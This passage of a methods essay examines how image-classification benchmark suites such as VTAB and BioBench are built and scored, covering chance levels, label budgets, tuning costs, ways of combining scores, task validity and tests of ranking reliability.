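Scores should also be well above chance, and chance differs between tasks. Guessing gets about 25% on KITTI, which has four classes, and about 0.25% on SUN397, which has 397. Equally high accuracies on two tasks are therefore not always equally good results. An accuracy of 51% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score on KITTI, but about half of the way on SUN397.

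A simple rule can screen out saturated datasets, but it should account for the size of the test set. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of tests for language models, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) excluded benchmarks where the normalised gap between the best and the median model was below 0.05. On CIFAR-100, the best of the nine frozen models leads the median by 1.5 points, or 0.016 of the best score. By that measure, the rule would exclude CIFAR-100, although the gap is five standard errors.

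### Fixed or varied label budgets

A fixed budget such as VTAB's 1,000 labels keeps the protocol simple, and a small budget preserves differences between models that a full training set can hide. Across VTAB's 19 tasks, the network pretrained with ImageNet's labels beat the one without pretraining by 23.5 points with 1,000 labels per task and by 14.3 points with full training sets.

Varying the label budget shows whether a ranking holds for people with fewer or more labels, but averaging over several budgets can hide changes in the ranking. In the few-label suite, FlexMatch with CLIP and LoRA beats training on labels alone by 0.5 points on average over all 12 settings, but it is 3.4 points behind with the smaller budgets and 4.3 points ahead with the larger ones. Without the CLEVR dataset, the two methods are about level with the larger budgets, and FlexMatch is 4.4 points behind with the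 smaller ones.

Each extra budget also requires another full set of training runs, so with fixed computing time, a designer may have to choose between testing more budgets and repeating one budget with different labelled images.

### Tuning and cost

Freezing the backbones leaves few settings to tune, but the models may rank differently after fine-tuning. On VTAB, Zhai and colleagues compared a network pretrained with all of ImageNet's labels to one pretrained with a tenth of them plus the self-supervised Rotation task. The second network scored 0.8 points lower after fine-tuning, but 4.5 points lower with a linear classifier on frozen features.

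A suite that allows fine-tuning also needs a way to choose the settings. Zhang and colleagues report that settings chosen with the few-label suite's seven label-free criteria scored, on average, 2.6 points below the best available ones, compared with 8.9 points for random settings.

Adjusted mutual information alone came within 2.8 points of the best, so a single criterion can provide most of the benefit of all seven. But the choice of criterion matters a lot, because the one based on the nuclear norm fell 12.0 points short, which is worse than random. Even with all seven, the shortfall had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across datasets and methods, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

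Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute. Fang and colleagues searched 6,840 combinations of network, dataset and settings. VTAB needs much less compute with 1,000 labels per task. Fine-tuning and evaluating a ResNet-50 on the whole suite with one choice of settings then takes three hours on an Nvidia P100, an older graphics card.

Evaluating a model on a large suite takes time even when the backbone is frozen. BioBench has 337 GB of images, and Stevens gives the running time for a ViT-L network on one graphics card as six hours in the abstract but about one hour in the main text. Either time is short enough for small research groups to evaluate new models themselves.

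### Combining the scores

The choice of summary score can decide which model wins. Suppose three models have the following invented scores, in per cent, on three datasets.

| Model | Birds | Scenes | Counting | Mean | Mean rank | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80.0 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 30 | 70.0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 94 | 84 | 54 | 77.3 | 2.00 | 0.73 |

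The mean rank is the average of a model's places on the three datasets, so lower is better. The normalised mean first rescales each dataset so that its lowest score $s_{\min}$ becomes 0 and its highest score $s_{\max}$ becomes 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Model A has the highest mean because it does best at counting, where the scores differ most. Model B has the best mean rank because it comes first on two datasets, and its 40-point deficit at counting affects its mean rank no more than any other last place would. Model C has the highest normalised mean because it is never far behind the leader relative to the spread of scores. The plain mean suits someone who will use the model equally often for all three tasks and for whom all mistakes are equally serious.

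Adding a saturated dataset on which C scores 99.6%, A 99.5% and B 99.4% leaves the order by plain mean as A, C, B. But the mean ranks become 1.75 for C, 2.00 for B and 2.25 for A, so C overtakes B. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, B and C would be only 20 images apart. The normalised mean still puts C first, but it is also sensitive to this small gap, and B would lead if the two models' scores on the added dataset were swapped.

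A floor effect can change which model has the best mean rank. SigLIP 2 has the highest mean score on BioBench, but among the 11 models in the published table, DINOv2 has the best mean rank, at 3.11 against 3.22 for SigLIP 2. That lead depends on the plankton task, where all the scores are close to chance and DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 by 0.2 points. Without that task, SigLIP 2 has the better mean rank, at 3.25 against 3.38.

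As one remedy, Zhai and colleagues sorted accuracies into buckets one percentage point wide and gave all models in a bucket the same rank. In the invented example, the three models would tie on the saturated dataset and B would keep its lead. On VTAB with full training sets, where several tasks are saturated, the buckets raised the tau between the mean rank and the plain mean from 0.925 to 0.957. With 1,000 labels per task, they made almost no difference (0.873 and 0.877).

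Dehghani and colleagues also mention the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, as a way to stop tasks with the most room for improvement from dominating. But it depends on ratios, so very low scores can have a large effect. A rise from 3.6 to 9.2 on BioBench's beluga task would raise it about as much as a rise from 30 to 77 on any other task.

### Whether the tasks measure different things

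A suite's average is easier to interpret if its tasks measure the skills their names suggest. Desai and colleagues checked this for 56 benchmarks, using 53 models and two ideas from the social sciences. Tests have convergent validity if those of the same skill rank models similarly, and discriminant validity if those of different skills agree less. Of the benchmarks, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and 39 tested aspects of safety such as bias. All were for language models, so the results don't apply directly to image classification.

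Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, which suggests that the two labels don't describe separate skills. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In a regression, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

BioBench has two tasks on recognising behaviour (KABR and MammalNet) and two on naming plants (Herbarium19 and Pl@ntNet). Across the published scores of the 11 models, Spearman's rho is 0.95 between the two behaviour tasks and 0.84 between the two plant tasks, but only 0.21 to 0.62 between a behaviour task and a plant task. For example, BioCLIP 2 comes first on both plant tasks and sixth on both behaviour tasks.

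BioBench therefore seems to measure at least two different abilities. But the behaviour images come from videos and the plant images are photographs, so the difference may be due to format, as it often was in the language benchmarks. A behaviour task with still photographs would help settle this.

### Three tests of a useful ranking

A useful ranking should pass three tests:

- It should stay much the same with new random seeds and, when labels are limited, with different labelled images.
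- The differences between models should exceed their paired error, which takes into account that all the models classified the same test images.
- It should predict the order of the models on tasks outside the suite.

For the second test, the suite's average needs its own margin of error. If $SE_t$ is the paired standard error of the difference between two models on task $t$, and the tasks have separate test sets, the standard error of their average difference over $T$ tasks is

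$$SE = \frac{1}{T} \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} SE_t^2}$$

This formula doesn't account for chance in the choice of tasks, so the third test is necessary as well.

The next table records what the papers that introduced four of the suites report.

| Suite | New seeds and labels | Paired error | Tasks outside the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | Three seeds, same labelled images | No | Yes |
| Few-label suite | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | No |
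| Applied datasets | Error bars in an appendix | No | Only by holding out its own tasks |
| BioBench | No | Only intervals for single scores | No |

VTAB has the best evidence on the third test. Its ranking of 16 methods predicted their order on most left-out tasks better than the Visual Decathlon's ranking did, including on some tasks that only the Visual Decathlon contains. All 16 methods were from 2019 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how well VTAB would predict the order of today's leading models.

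Stevens tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts BioBench scores, but not whether BioBench predicts scores on other tasks. The published table allows a partial check of the second question because it includes NeWT, a collection of varied tasks using wildlife photographs from citizen scientists, which isn't counted in the BioBench mean. Across the 11 models, NeWT scores have a rank correlation (rho) of almost 0.9 with the BioBench mean and 0.73 with ImageNet accuracy. The higher correlation with BioBench is encouraging, but 11 models are too few to show that it is the better predictor.

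The second test would be the easiest to add because it needs no new training. According to Stevens, BioBench's individual predictions are public, so other researchers could calculate paired errors from them. The first test takes more compute because it requires training the models or probes again. It matters most for the few-label suite, where a single labelled photograph can represent a whole class.
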